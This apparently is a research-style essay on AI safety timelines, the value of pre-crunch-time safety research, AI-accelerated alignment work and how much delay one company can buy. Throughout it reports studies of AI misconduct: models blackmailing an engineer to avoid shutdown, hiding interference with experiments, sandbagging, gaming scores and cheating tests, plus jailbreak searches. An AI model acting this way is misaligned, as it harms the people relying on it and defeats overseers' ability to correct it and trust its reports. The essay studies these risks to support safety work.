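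They then weighed how good the future would be if people did avoid a takeover. Each researcher multiplied four rough probabilities, including the chance of avoiding an extreme concentration of power and the chance that people with good enough values end up in charge. The results were 0.21 for 2027, 0.27 for 2035 and 0.14 for 2045 from one of them, and 0.044, 0.068 and 0.043 from the other. Both therefore thought 2035 the best date, by 29% and 54% over 2027. (The first researcher's four factors for 2045 actually multiply to about 0.16, which narrows the gap a little but doesn't change the order.)

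Suppose a researcher could cut the risk of AI takeover by one percentage point if AI research became fully automated in 2035. To do as much good by preparing for automation in 2027, the researcher would have to cut the risk in that case by about 1.3 to 1.5 points. The two thought it plausible that well-informed people who could start at once would achieve this, and advised them to focus on short timelines. They advised funders to think more about 2035, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two.

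This advice is about which future to prepare for, and it gives no reason to want AI sooner. A delay from 2027 to 2035 might make each researcher less influential while making the world much safer. By the two researchers' estimates, it would probably reduce the risk of takeover, and it would make the future better if no takeover occurred. The case for a further delay to 2045 is less clear, because they thought the value of the future would fall again, mainly as authoritarian governments gained influence.

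### A worked illustration

The benefit of an extra year depends on how many years remain. Suppose the risk falls by five points each time the total amount of safety work doubles, counting only work done from now on. With four years left at constant effort, the field will do four years' worth of work. One more ordinary year raises the total to five, which is log₂(5/4), or about 0.32, of a doubling, and lowers the risk by 1.6 points. If AI assistants or new recruits let the field do five times as much work in the extra year, the total reaches nine and the risk falls by 5.9 points.

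| Years left without the extra one | One more ordinary year | One more year at five times the effort |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.9 points | 9.0 points |
| 4 | 1.6 points | 5.9 points |
| 7 | 1.0 point | 3.9 points |
| 10 | 0.7 points | 2.9 points |

The busy year adds as much work as five ordinary years, but its gain is less than five times that of one ordinary year, because each further doubling takes more work. With four years left, its gain is 3.6 times as large. If the field's past work also counts, and equals another four years' worth, the gains at four years drop to about 0.9 points for the ordinary year and 3.5 for the busy one.

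People with short timelines should therefore value an extra year more, even if they agree with everyone else about how hard alignment is. Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028, a little over two years away, while the survey's median for AGI was 2033. These milestones differ slightly, but someone using the first date would value an ordinary extra year at nearly three points, and someone using the second would value it at about one.

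Uncertainty about when advanced AI will arrive also makes an extra year more valuable. It lowers the risk by 1.8 points on average if there is an even chance of having two years or ten, but by only 1.1 points if there are exactly six.

If the amount of work done each year has long grown at a steady rate, the total grows at the same rate, so each extra year adds the same fraction of a doubling no matter when it comes. An extra year in either 2030 or 2045 would lower the risk by about 0.7 points at 10% growth and about 1.6 points at 25%.

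The drop of five points per doubling of time is an assumption, but the forum forecast gives it some loose support. The midpoints of the forecast's periods from 2025 to 2060 are about 5.5, 13 and 28 years after 2022, so each five-point drop takes slightly more than a doubling of the time. Greenblatt's figures suggest a larger drop per doubling. If Plan E amounts to one month of useful time, which is a guess, Plan A's ten years are almost seven doublings, at about ten points each. Again, part of that drop comes from political will.

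A rule of this kind also implies that the first months help most, which contradicts Kokotajlo's argument. Under the rule, a company that lengthened its pause from one month to three would gain 1.6 doublings and lower the risk by about eight points. Kokotajlo thinks three months would probably not be enough to find the hidden failures or redo a training run, so on his view the extra two months might achieve almost nothing unless the pause continued beyond that.

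## What does safety research done now buy for crunch time?

A pause of a few months may be too short, but researchers can prepare for it. At the start, they will have to decide what to test, get their tools working on the new model and divide up the work. They can practise most of this on weaker systems, and Nardo bases the case for present-day research on the value of this practice.

### The weak-proxy argument

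Nardo thinks today's models are poor substitutes for the dangerous ones to come. If about 90% of the work that matters therefore happens in early crunch time, most of it will fall to the few researchers with access to those models, when each day of delay is very expensive for their company. Nardo concludes that these researchers' time will be so scarce that it is worth spending months now to save them days, or even hours, during crunch time.

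The experiments can be worth running even though they teach researchers little, because even a little information is valuable to people who have no time to collect it themselves. Nardo sometimes compares the experiments to soldiers practising with rubber bullets, but thinks laser tag is probably a closer comparison.

Suppose a researcher worries that a dangerous model might hide flaws in its code from the weaker model that checks it. Following Nardo's method, the researcher thinks through how this could happen, picks a step that seems uncertain, builds a small version of it with a current model and keeps only the rough lesson. In early crunch time, the company's researchers would have the real model and its deployment plan. They could ask a team of attackers to try to cause a catastrophe under that plan, and the results would apply to the actual deployment.

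For the same reason, Nardo does not want researchers to practise by writing safety cases for current models. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe to use. The best safety case for a current model is that the model is too weak to do much harm, and that argument won't work for a powerful model.

The 90% figure is a guess, but we can use invented numbers to see what it implies. Suppose 1,000 researchers work for three years before crunch time and do a tenth of the work that matters, and 200 researchers at one company then do the rest. If early crunch time lasts a year, each person would have to get as much done in a day as an earlier researcher did in about four and a half months, which fits Nardo's exchange of months for days. If it lasts only a month, each person would have to do about 4.4 years' worth of earlier work every day, which is hard to believe unless AI assistants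 do nearly all of it. In a very short early crunch time, most of the work that matters might not happen.

### A crunch time of 24 hours

Anthropic has already tried something like early crunch time, according to the system card (safety report) for Claude Mythos Preview. The company used to let staff use a new model as soon as checks made during training looked acceptable. This time it waited 24 hours before allowing the first deployable version into tools such as Claude Code, where the model can act on its own. Meanwhile, staff from the alignment, interpretability and security teams ran about a dozen checks in parallel, including an automated audit and a replay of a week of real coding requests. They also looked for signs that the model was deliberately doing badly on tests of dangerous abilities, and tried to get it to steal its own weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). They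 found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals, and the company went ahead with internal use.

The most concerning behaviours appeared only afterwards, while staff were using the model under monitoring. Anthropic gave several reasons why the checks had missed them. Its automated auditor was poor at simulating very long working sessions, and the worst behaviours were so rare that finding them takes many transcripts. Because only a few testers had access, the model was tested in fewer kinds of situations. The deadline encouraged people to look for blatant failures.

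Rare misbehavior is easy to miss in testing. If a model misbehaves in one session out of 10,000, testers who run 2,300 sessions have about a 20% chance of seeing it at least once, and they would need about 30,000 sessions for a 95% chance. Anthropic runs 2,300 sessions in its standard audit, but it aims them at awkward situations, which should improve the odds.

This trial supports the expectation that time will be short, whether or not Mythos Preview was dangerous enough to meet Nardo's definition. It also suggests that researchers' hours won't be the only thing in short supply, because extra staff could not have produced weeks of varied, realistic use in a day. Anthropic concluded that it should rehearse its tests on an even earlier version of the model, and it is building more evaluations that run inside the tools its engineers use, both of which take time beforehand to save hours later.

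The premise about the cost of delay is less secure. Nardo suggested a billion dollars of revenue a day, plus the risk of losing a winner-take-all race. That is $365 billion a year, far more than any company earned from AI models in 2025. Postponing internal use also slows a company's research, but it reduces sales only if the public release slips as well.

Still, companies may not wait long. *What's the short timeline plan?*, a post by a member of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, imagines a company that will follow any safety plan that delays it by no more than three months. It also assumes no major breakthroughs, so researchers have only improved versions of today's methods. Under these assumptions, nearly everything the company could use in its three months would come from earlier work, which would make present research more valuable than Nardo's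 90% suggests.

### Lessons, tools and people

Nardo expects present research to help by showing researchers what to try first. Suppose a team in early crunch time has two candidate methods, only one of which works, and needs four days to set up and test each. If the team picks at random, it will take six days on average to get the working method running. If an earlier experiment on a weak model points to the right method 70% of the time, the average falls to 5.2 days. An experiment that took somebody three months would then have saved the team less than a day. The team would use only the experiment's ranking of the two methods, not its exact scores.

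Researchers can also reuse their software. Nardo mentions TransformerLens and Inspect, a framework for running tests on AI models. Another example is Petri, an open-source program that audits a model by playing out simulated situations with it. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) used it on 14 models from six companies in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*. Such programs may need changes for each generation of models, as Anthropic's trouble with long sessions shows, but adapting them takes less time than writing new ones.

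Some of this preparation now aims to help AI assistants. *Automating AI Safety* reports that AI coding agents made small mistakes with widely used software such as PyTorch and much larger ones with specialised interpretability packages. It proposes having an agent work through real tasks with a package and write a guide based on its errors, so that later agents don't repeat them. The paper estimates that each of its proposed projects would take between a week and three months. Connecting many such pieces would take longer. One researcher who wants to automate safety research outside the large companies thought that setting up all the infrastructure could take more than two years, which is too long to leave until crunch time.

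Finally, safety research done now shows who is good at what. In Nardo's example, people learn that Jones is good at large-scale interpretability and Smith at finding ways around control measures. A company that knows this can give each of them the right job on the first day of crunch time. Nobody seems to have measured how much time this saves. Knowing Jones's skills saves no time if she works somewhere else and the company won't give her access to the model.

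### Do results survive the next generation of models?

We can't yet test whether today's results will hold for a system capable of causing a catastrophe, but we can check whether results from earlier models held for later ones. Anthropic's work on blackmail includes both a failure and a success.

In 2025 Anthropic published experiments in which models from several developers, acting as agents in fictional scenarios, sometimes blackmailed an engineer who was about to shut them down. Claude Opus 4 did this in up to 96% of trials. Anthropic's 2026 follow-up, *Teaching Claude why*, reports that nearly all of the safety training for the Claude 4 models used ordinary chat, in which a model learns to give answers that people rate highly. This was enough when people mostly chatted with the models, but it did not carry over to models that use tools and act for themselves. When researchers repeated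 a smaller version of the training on a small model, its rate of misaligned behaviour fell only slightly and soon levelled off.

The researchers then looked for better training data, using Claude Sonnet 4. They measured how often it misbehaved in tests of blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. Training it on examples of a model resisting very similar temptations reduced the average rate only from 22% to 15%. When they rewrote the examples so that the model also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to 3%. They got the same improvement from a dataset 28 times smaller, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. This dataset looked much less like the tests, so the researchers had more reason to expect the improvement to hold in other situations. Separately, training on a large set of documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to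 follow, along with stories about well-behaved AIs, reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%.

Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the blackmail test. Anthropic changed several parts of its training, so the scores don't show how much each change contributed. They may also overstate how well the models would behave outside a test. Simon Willison, a software developer, quoted a passage from Haiku 4.5's system card in which Anthropic declined to report full results from the test suite. The model had often remarked that the scenarios looked like tests, so Anthropic did not trust its behaviour there to represent what it would do in a real emergency.

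Results from other developers' models are mixed. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) measured how often models avoided continuing a misaligned course of action after being shown its start. GPT-5.2 avoided it about 94% of the time and Claude Haiku 4.5 about 92%, compared with 58% for the much older Claude 3 Haiku. A model's release date predicted its score better than its size did. Haiku 4.5 outscored the larger but slightly older Sonnet 4.5 (76%), probably because its safety training was more recent. This is what we would expect if developers were carrying useful methods from one generation to the next. Even so, most models openly pointed out the earlier misbehaviour less than 10% of the time.

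Knowledge of particular weaknesses carries over much less well. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (Mitra, 2026) used an automated search to find prompts that drew harmful answers from four generations of Google's Gemma models. The search succeeded in 33.7% of attempts on Gemma 3, 19.0% on the generation before it and 12.3% on the one after. When Mitra tried the prompts found on one generation against the others, only 1.4% to 7.9% worked. Cataloguing one generation's weaknesses would therefore have taught a researcher little about the next generation's, though the search program worked on all four. The evidence is limited, because Mitra ran the search only three times per model and makes no claim of statistical significance.

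A broader comparison suggests that qualitative results last longer than exact figures, as Nardo's advice to keep only the qualitative lesson would predict. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) reports results from the same safety tests, run in two phases on eight releases from four model families. Between the phases, attacks on the GPT and Claude families became more successful, by 8% and 10% overall, while attacks on Pixtral and Qwen became less successful, by 7% and 5%. For GPT, attacks that combined images and text became 18% more successful, while text-only attacks became 4% less successful. In both phases, though, Pixtral's answers were the most harmful and Claude's the least.

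All these comparisons are between models that could do only limited damage. Anthropic cautioned that its models were not yet capable enough for a tendency to blackmail to be catastrophic, and that its methods might not keep working as models improve. If a later model can recognise every test and hide its aims, even a decade of steady results from weaker models might not predict its behaviour.

### Experiments that mislead people

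Nardo's argument assumes that a weak experiment wastes a little effort at worst. A reader of the 2025 thread objected that weak experiments can do harm. An ideal reasoner would give a poor experiment very little weight and could never be worse off for seeing it, but people may give it too much weight and enter crunch time with confident, mistaken beliefs instead of knowing that they are ignorant. They would then work more slowly or miss a fatal problem altogether.

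Nardo agreed that this was a real problem and said it was part of the reason for writing the argument down. Nardo thinks experienced researchers know not to rely on the exact numbers and tell others so, but junior researchers tend to rely on them anyway because they mistake the warnings for modesty.

The reader was not satisfied, and suspected that experienced researchers make the same mistake. Many experiments don't measure, even roughly, what their designers think they measure. The reader thought the results of such experiments should be ignored completely, including any qualitative lesson. Another participant noted that theoretical work deserves at least as much suspicion, because it is a step further removed from the real systems.

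If the team with two candidate methods uses the earlier experiment only to choose which method to test first, a wrong result delays it by four days. If the team trusts the result enough to skip the test, it has a 30% chance of deploying a dangerous model with a method that fails. The same experiment can therefore save less than a day or contribute to a disaster, depending on how much the team trusts it.

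The blackmail scores could have misled people in this way, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a blackmail rate near zero after Anthropic trained it on scenarios similar to the test, but still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 did. Lynch and colleagues also looked for new failures in 2026 models and found models that secretly changed code, helped users commit fraud, mislabelled transcripts and coached people to disclose confidential information. In one simulated research project, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with an experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid the interference in 11 of them. Ten of the other eleven models never hid any interference. The researchers warn against ranking models by these rates, since they tuned the scenario on a few of the models.

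These results support the objection, because a perfect score on one test revealed little about nearby dangers. They also support Nardo, because researchers needed more experiments on present models to find that out. The objection seems strongest against a single reassuring result that nobody follows up on.

### How much is a month of research worth later?

In reply to Nardo's exchange rate of months of research now for days of crunch time, one participant said they believed particularly good research now can trade one for one with crunch time, and another agreed about the best current research. How far apart the two rates are depends partly on whose time the research saves. If one person spends a month building a tool that saves 30 colleagues a day each, the tool saves 30 person-days, or about a month.

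The table shows what different rates imply for a researcher who has three years, or 36 months, before crunch time.

| What a month of research now saves in crunch time | What three years of research saves |
|---|---|
| One day, for one person | 36 person-days |
| One month for one project in ten, one day for the rest | about 140 person-days |
| One day, for each of 30 people | 1,080 person-days |
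| One month, for one person | 1,080 person-days |

At the lowest rate, three years of research is worth little more than one extra researcher during a 30-day early crunch time. Someone who believed this rate would have good reason to spend much of the three years trying to get into a position to help during crunch time, for instance by joining a leading company and learning its systems. At the highest rate, the research is worth far more than what the researcher could do in person during a short crunch time, so the researcher should continue it.

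The one-for-one rate was claimed only for the best research, and people can't reliably tell in advance which projects will be the best. If only one project in ten is that good, the three years save about 140 person-days, which is closer to the bottom of the table than the top. Choosing work that many people will use is probably the most reliable way to save more time.

*Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research*, a 2025 post, suggests another reason why the rate might be high. It compares two simple models of the work that people and AIs will do. In the additive model, their contributions add up, so if people supply 10 units of research and AIs supply 90, one more unit from a person raises the total by 1%. In the multiplicative model, people direct and judge the AIs' work, so progress depends on human understanding multiplied by the AIs' output. Raising human understanding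 from 10 units to 11 then raises progress by 10%. According to the post, understanding built now could be worth ten times as much at crunch time.

One commenter doubted that good human supervisors would be the bottleneck for long and expected more benefit from work on scalable oversight, the methods people use to supervise AIs whose work they can't fully check. Better oversight would let a company use stronger AIs at the same level of risk, which would help every research topic at once. The author replied that nobody has a scientific way of estimating that risk, so it can't be held at a fixed level. The commenter thought it would be enough to compare deployment plans that worry the safety team equally. If the commenter is right, that affects which research to do now, but both sides think that some research done before crunch time will be very useful during it.

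### Leaving the large projects for later

If AI will soon do much of the engineering in safety research, some projects may be better left for later. *Automating AI Safety* gives the example of a researcher who could spend seven months on one large project that needs a lot of engineering. The researcher could instead write a detailed plan for it, finish ten small projects in six months, and then complete the large one in two more, with AI agents doing most of the work. After eight months the researcher would have finished eleven projects instead of one, and the large one would be done only a month later.

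The gain depends on AI improving quickly enough to cut the large project from seven months to two. If AI cuts it only to five months, the researcher will finish in month eleven, four months later than by starting at once. If crunch time begins in month nine, the researcher will have ten small results and an unfinished tool. This risk is modest for someone with three years left, who can start the large project early in the second year if AI still can't help much.

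The same team makes an exception for large projects that speed up a lot of later work, which it thinks should not wait. One example is ControlArena, the UK AI Security Institute's software for testing control methods. The team also argues against a general policy of waiting for better AI, because people will need time to fit capable AIs into real projects and will do so faster if they already have the tools and experience.

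The commenter who favoured scalable oversight listed similar work to do before crunch time. The list included whatever researchers need to use AI assistants safely, and also conceptual research and policy, which AI may not speed up much. It also included problems that a few years of effort could turn into ones AI can speed up. Interpretability may be an example. People may have to work out for themselves what counts as a good explanation of a model's inner workings, but once they have a precise definition, AIs could search for explanations that meet it.

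An interpretability researcher who worried about doing such work at the wrong time still saw two reasons not to postpone too much of it. First, conceptual ideas are hard to develop without running some experiments, even ones that AI could later do faster. Second, nobody can be sure which kinds of research AI will take over first, so it would be unwise to drop everything that looks easy to automate.

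Postponing also depends on AI helping safety researchers at least as soon as it helps their companies build stronger models. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* forecasts that AI will help sooner in most areas of capabilities research, which have clearer measures of success and depend more on engineering than on new ideas. The author spent about a week on the forecast and warns that it is very uncertain. If it is right, the AI that could finish the large project in two months may arrive only after companies have used similar AI to bring crunch time forward.

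## How far can AI systems stretch the time available for safety research?

AI assistants can help researchers do more in the same amount of time. One measure of this gain is effective time, which is calendar time multiplied by how many times faster the work goes with AI. A safety team that works three times as fast with AI gets three effective years out of one calendar year, two more than without AI. A company that can delay only briefly could gain a lot this way, because it would give up none of its lead.

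### An estimate of six extra years

A participant in the 2025 thread quoted one such estimate by Ryan Greenblatt, for a company that takes no more than four years to build AI able to outperform top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Greenblatt supposes, "quite optimistically", that the company first has a year with AIs that triple the rate of research labour, then a year with AIs that multiply it by ten. He halves the benefit because the company needs time to fit the AIs into its work, incurs a safety tax, and finds safety research hard to speed up. That leaves about six extra effective years.

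We can roughly reproduce this figure. The first year supplies three years' worth of work, two more than usual, and the second supplies nine more than usual. Half of eleven is 5.5. In general, the extra effective years are

(1 − f) × [t₁(s₁ − 1) + t₂(s₂ − 1)],

where t is the length of each stage in years, s is the speed-up during that stage and f is the fraction of the benefit lost. The table changes one input at a time.

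| Change to the estimate | Extra effective years |
|---|---|
| None | 5.5 |
| The year at three times the speed never happens | 4.5 |
| The second year's AIs multiply labour by five, not ten | 3.0 |
| Three quarters of the benefit disappears, not half | 2.8 |
| The tenfold stage lasts three months | 2.1 |
| The tenfold stage never happens | 1.0 |

Most of the gain comes from the tenfold AIs. Greenblatt expects them to appear less than a year before AI that beats the top experts, so the three-month row is a realistic possibility. Greenblatt also points out that these AIs could be capable enough to sabotage the safety work. Before relying on them, a company would need good evidence that they won't, and it would have to gather that evidence with much less help from AI.

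The estimate also depends on how much of the work AI can speed up. Losing half the benefit of a tenfold speedup from AI leaves research going 5.5 times as fast. By Amdahl's law, the parts of a job that aren't sped up limit the speed of the whole, so AI would have to do about 91% of the work ten times faster to reach that overall speed if the other 9% stayed at its old speed. Greenblatt's halving may therefore overstate how much AI would speed up research.

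### When a test can score the work

The most encouraging experiment of 2026 came from Anthropic and its fellowship programme. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked copies of Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten known failures in small open models, including deception, giving in to jailbreaks, and sycophancy (abandoning the truth to agree with a user).

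Five copies worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each copy read earlier research, devised a training method, wrote the code and trained a model for about half an hour on one chip. It then saw the score and tried again. The score combined three to five public benchmarks, and a method earned nothing unless it improved on all of them. The researchers rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, and they kept one more benchmark hidden from the agents.

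For all ten failures, the agents' top-scoring method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. In almost every setting, they improved behaviour in simulated conversations run with Petri, the auditing program described in the last section.

For comparison, 28 safety researchers with an average of 2.5 years in the field proposed methods for seven of the ten failures, each working for up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after 6.4 hours on average. The agents did no better when they started from the humans' ideas.

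We can't infer a speed-up from this comparison. The humans each proposed a method once and never saw a score, while the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts, which overstates their performance because some high scores are luck. Chen and colleagues also say the comparison isn't direct. The costs are clearer. At their figure of about $4 an hour per agent, five agents running for the full 48 hours cost about $960, not counting the chips that train the models. Eight hours of one human researcher's time cost the team $1,200.

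They also ran an early test of Nardo's suggestion that one generation of models could do much of the safety work for the next. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, it tried more than 50 sets of training data. The best one, with about 2,400 examples, brought the early version to 65% on an automated audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released.

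If this result held for harder problems, a few days of AI work could replace much of a long training effort. But the audit covered only the same ten failures, and the early version had already received some alignment-related training. Nobody checked whether the improvement would survive the extensive further training that companies use to make a model more capable. Chen and colleagues caution that the result does not directly apply to alignment overall.

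### When only an expert can judge it

The same model, Claude Opus 4.8, did much worse on research that had no score to improve. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues tested this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), using the main questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. For each question, they gave an agent six days, $3,000 of Anthropic API credits, further credits for chips, and web access. The original authors then reviewed the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

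The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents chose directions similar to the authors' own, then tested their ideas on small datasets, some of them handmade or synthetic, and presented weak negative results as important findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the API budget unspent.

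Each agent also sent its drafts to AI reviewers. In dozens of rounds, the reviewers never recommended acceptance, and they noticed many of the problems that the human authors later raised. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their existing findings. GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's own agent software, repeated one project and failed in nearly all the same ways.

The study covered only two papers, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the drafts. They may also have preferred their own way of answering the question. Such a preference probably doesn't explain the rejections, since the AI reviewers, which had no rival paper, also rejected the drafts. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the study with newer models and more papers, which matters because the models are improving quickly.

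### What the companies measure

In September 2026 OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), its research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent time for every workday of human labour by mid-August. But people still had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

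eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* says the figure of 3.1 shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. The figure also does not mean that research went three or four times as fast, since agents may spend many hours on work that a person would have done quickly or skipped. High-level planning was also a minimal part of the agents' output.

Anthropic instead measures the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads," meaning Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, that share is 26%, up from less than 1% in February 2026. Claude either leads or collaborates on more than 90% of the work, but Anthropic has not found any part that Claude does fully autonomously.

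If Claude did its 26% of the work instantly and everything else continued at the old speed, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. For the pace to double, the other 74% would also have to take about a third less time. This may have happened in some teams, since Claude helps with most of that work too, but Anthropic has found no sustained doubling of its own pace. Anthropic as a whole therefore does not seem to have reached Greenblatt's first stage, which amounts to research at twice its normal speed after the losses.

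Part of the reason may be that people cannot keep up with what the AI produces. In The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic describes human code review as its new bottleneck and calls this a textbook case of Amdahl's law.

The companies collected all these figures themselves, and none measures the speed of safety research. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports in *When AI Builds AI* that evidence about the automation of AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examines Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, notes that it is hard to get calibrated answers from the kind of survey Anthropic used. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI research could speed up substantially before AI fully automated it.

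### Which safety work people can check

The two experiments suggest that AI speeds up safety research mostly where people can easily check the results. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute drew a similar distinction in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, before either experiment appeared. They call a task crisp if it has clear criteria for success, such as proving a theorem or writing code for an experiment. A task is fuzzy if it has no clear criteria and competent experts may disagree about the answer. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise, such as judging whether a picture contains a bus, but on others human judgement is systematically wrong.

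| Safety task | How people can check the result | What agents did in the two studies |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code and running experiments | Run it again | Did all of it without help |
| Reducing a failure that benchmarks already measure | Use a benchmark the agent has not seen | Succeeded on all ten failures |
| Choosing experiments that would answer an open question | Ask experts, who may need days | Produced two papers that the experts rejected |
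| Judging whether results from weak models apply to a dangerous one | No safe direct test | Neither study tried this |
| Combining all the evidence into a decision to deploy | No safe direct test | Neither study tried this |

Agents have improved quickly at the kind of work in the first row. CORE-Bench, for example, tests whether an AI can rerun the code behind a published paper and confirm its results. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had saturated the test fifteen months later.

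Capabilities research has more tasks with clear measures of success than safety research does, because a company can train a model, measure its performance and try again. Safety researchers have to judge what weak proxies imply about a dangerous model. In physics, later experiments usually correct wrong judgements, but safety researchers might discover their mistake only after deployment, when it is too late.

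Bowkis and colleagues also worry about how researchers combine evidence. Suppose a company runs five tests for scheming, and each misses a scheming model 20% of the time. If the tests fail independently, all five miss it about once in 3,000 cases. But if half of each test's misses come from a blind spot that all five share, then all five miss it in about one case in ten. Each test still misses 20% of the time, but an estimate of the overall risk that assumed independence would be far too low. Using AI systems as researchers makes shared blind spots more likely because copies of one model have the same weights and training.

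AI errors may also be harder for people to notice. Companies train models to produce work that human judges approve of, so the errors that remain will tend to be the ones judges miss. AIs also make mistakes that a person wouldn't think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that saves a test for scheming in a file called scheming_test.py, which could reveal the test to the model being tested.

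Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods their agents proposed. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a luckier score. A second AI read the agents' code and reasoning to catch such cases, and none of the methods the researchers reported involved cheating. The researchers warn that their agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection. Other models have cheated much more often when a task was too hard for them. For example, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time on impossible coding tasks.

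Nobody has a good estimate of how much safety work is easy to check. If AI did 70% of safety work ten times as fast and the rest stayed at its old speed, the work overall would go 2.7 times as fast. The tenfold year in Greenblatt's estimate would then add 1.7 effective years instead of 4.5. Even an infinitely fast AI could only make the work 3.3 times as fast unless people found a way to speed up the other 30%.

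Extra research could even do harm. If six effective years of research contain a serious shared error, a company might trust the results enough to deploy a model that it would have held back after less research.

### Safety work has to speed up more than capabilities work

Effective time measures how much safety research gets done. More of it improves a company's position only if safety research speeds up more than capabilities research does, or if the company holds capabilities constant while safety work continues.

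Suppose the research needed to build the first dangerous system would take four years without help from AI, and the safety team would do four years of work alongside it. If AI makes both kinds of research five times as fast, the system arrives in under ten months, and the safety team still does four years' worth of work. If AI makes capabilities research six times as fast and safety research only three times as fast, the system arrives in eight months, and the safety team does two years' worth of work, half of what it would have done without AI.

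Even a modest speed-up in safety research helps while AI capabilities are paused. During a six-month halt, a team working at three times its normal speed would do research that would otherwise take a year and a half. Any halt therefore becomes more valuable as AI assistants improve.

Greenblatt's estimate partly avoids the problem by starting from calendar dates. It assumes that the company gets a full year with the tenfold AIs, no matter how fast its capabilities research goes. If the company used those AIs to speed up that research, the year could shrink to a few months.

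At present there are good reasons to expect capabilities research to speed up more than safety research. One is the forecast in the last section that AI will help capabilities research sooner in most areas. Another, which Chen and colleagues raise, is that some serious failures may appear only when an agent works for days. Their agents could try an idea in half an hour, but if each try took three days, one machine could try only 1/144 as many ideas. OpenAI says that it "cannot assume" alignment and safety will keep pace.

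One mildly hopeful figure in Anthropic's data is that safety work used about 12% of the computing power the company spent on AI-driven research in a sample week in July 2026, compared with about 6% of the computing power it spent on all AI research. Safety teams may therefore be using AI agents at least as heavily as capabilities teams, relative to their size. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* adds that the figures are conservative, because when work helps safety and capabilities equally, Anthropic counts it as capabilities work. These shares don't measure how fast either kind of research is progressing.

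Gan's rule is that research speed rises with the square root of computing power. If that holds, a company that raised the share for safety from 6% to 24% would roughly double the speed of its safety research and slow its capabilities research by only about 10%. The rule may not hold for safety, and extra chips would do little for fuzzy tasks that have to wait for human judgement. But for tasks that need many quick experiments, like those Chen and colleagues gave their agents, moving some computing power to safety seems to hold back capabilities research much less than stopping it would.

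## How much time can one company buy by slowing down alone?

A company that halts its capabilities research gives its safety team time to work, but by acting alone it can postpone the danger by at most its lead over the nearest rival. Suppose the leading company would train the first catastrophe-capable system in June and its nearest rival would do so in October. The leader could postpone the danger until August by waiting two months. If it waited until the following year, the rival would still build such a system in October, so the delay would be only four months.

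Spreading the slowdown out does not raise this limit. A company that works at half speed for eight months loses as much of its lead as one that stops for four months. The table assumes the rival moves at a constant speed except where stated.

| What a company with a four-month lead does | Lead left afterwards |
|---|---|
| Stops for three months | 1 month |
| Works at half speed for six months | 1 month |
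| Stops for three months, while its rival steals work that saves it three weeks | Just over a week |
| Stops for three months, and its rival stops for one of them | 2 months |

The company will need whatever lead it has left after slowing down, because it still has to build the next system safely. If safe methods make each step take 25% longer, a rival that ignores them gains a fifth of a month every month and erases a one-month lead in five months.

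A rival that steals a finished method shrinks the lead at once, but a rival that mainly copies the leader slows down along with it. The leader therefore needs to know which kind of rival it has.

### How long are the leads?

In 2022 Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez guessed that the leading companies, such as OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, were more than six months ahead of less safety-conscious competitors. They added that the guess depended heavily on how soon advanced AI would arrive.

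By September 2026 several companies appeared to be near the top of the field, and on one general index OpenAI had no lead to use up by slowing down. Willison quoted results from Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, in which OpenAI's new flagship, GPT-6 Astra, scored 61. That was the same as OpenAI's previous model and five points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. GPT-6 Astra also trailed Muse Spark 1.3, which Meta had just released.

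Astra did improve on cybersecurity tests, scoring 100% on ExploitBench, where its predecessor had scored 78.5%, and 42.4% on the related ExploitGym, up from 30.3%. A model can therefore stand still on a general index while becoming much more dangerous in one respect. A company deciding how long to stop needs to know its lead in the dangerous ability, which a general ranking doesn't measure. There is also no obvious way to convert a five-point gap into months.

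Public scores also leave out unreleased models, so a company may be months ahead of its own latest product without its rivals being able to tell. In its November 2026 essay *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI raised the related complaint that it has to make decisions about slowing down without knowing what standards its rivals apply. A company that can't see its rivals' progress or precautions will probably underestimate how long it could safely wait, because it fears waiting too long.

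### OpenAI's August pause

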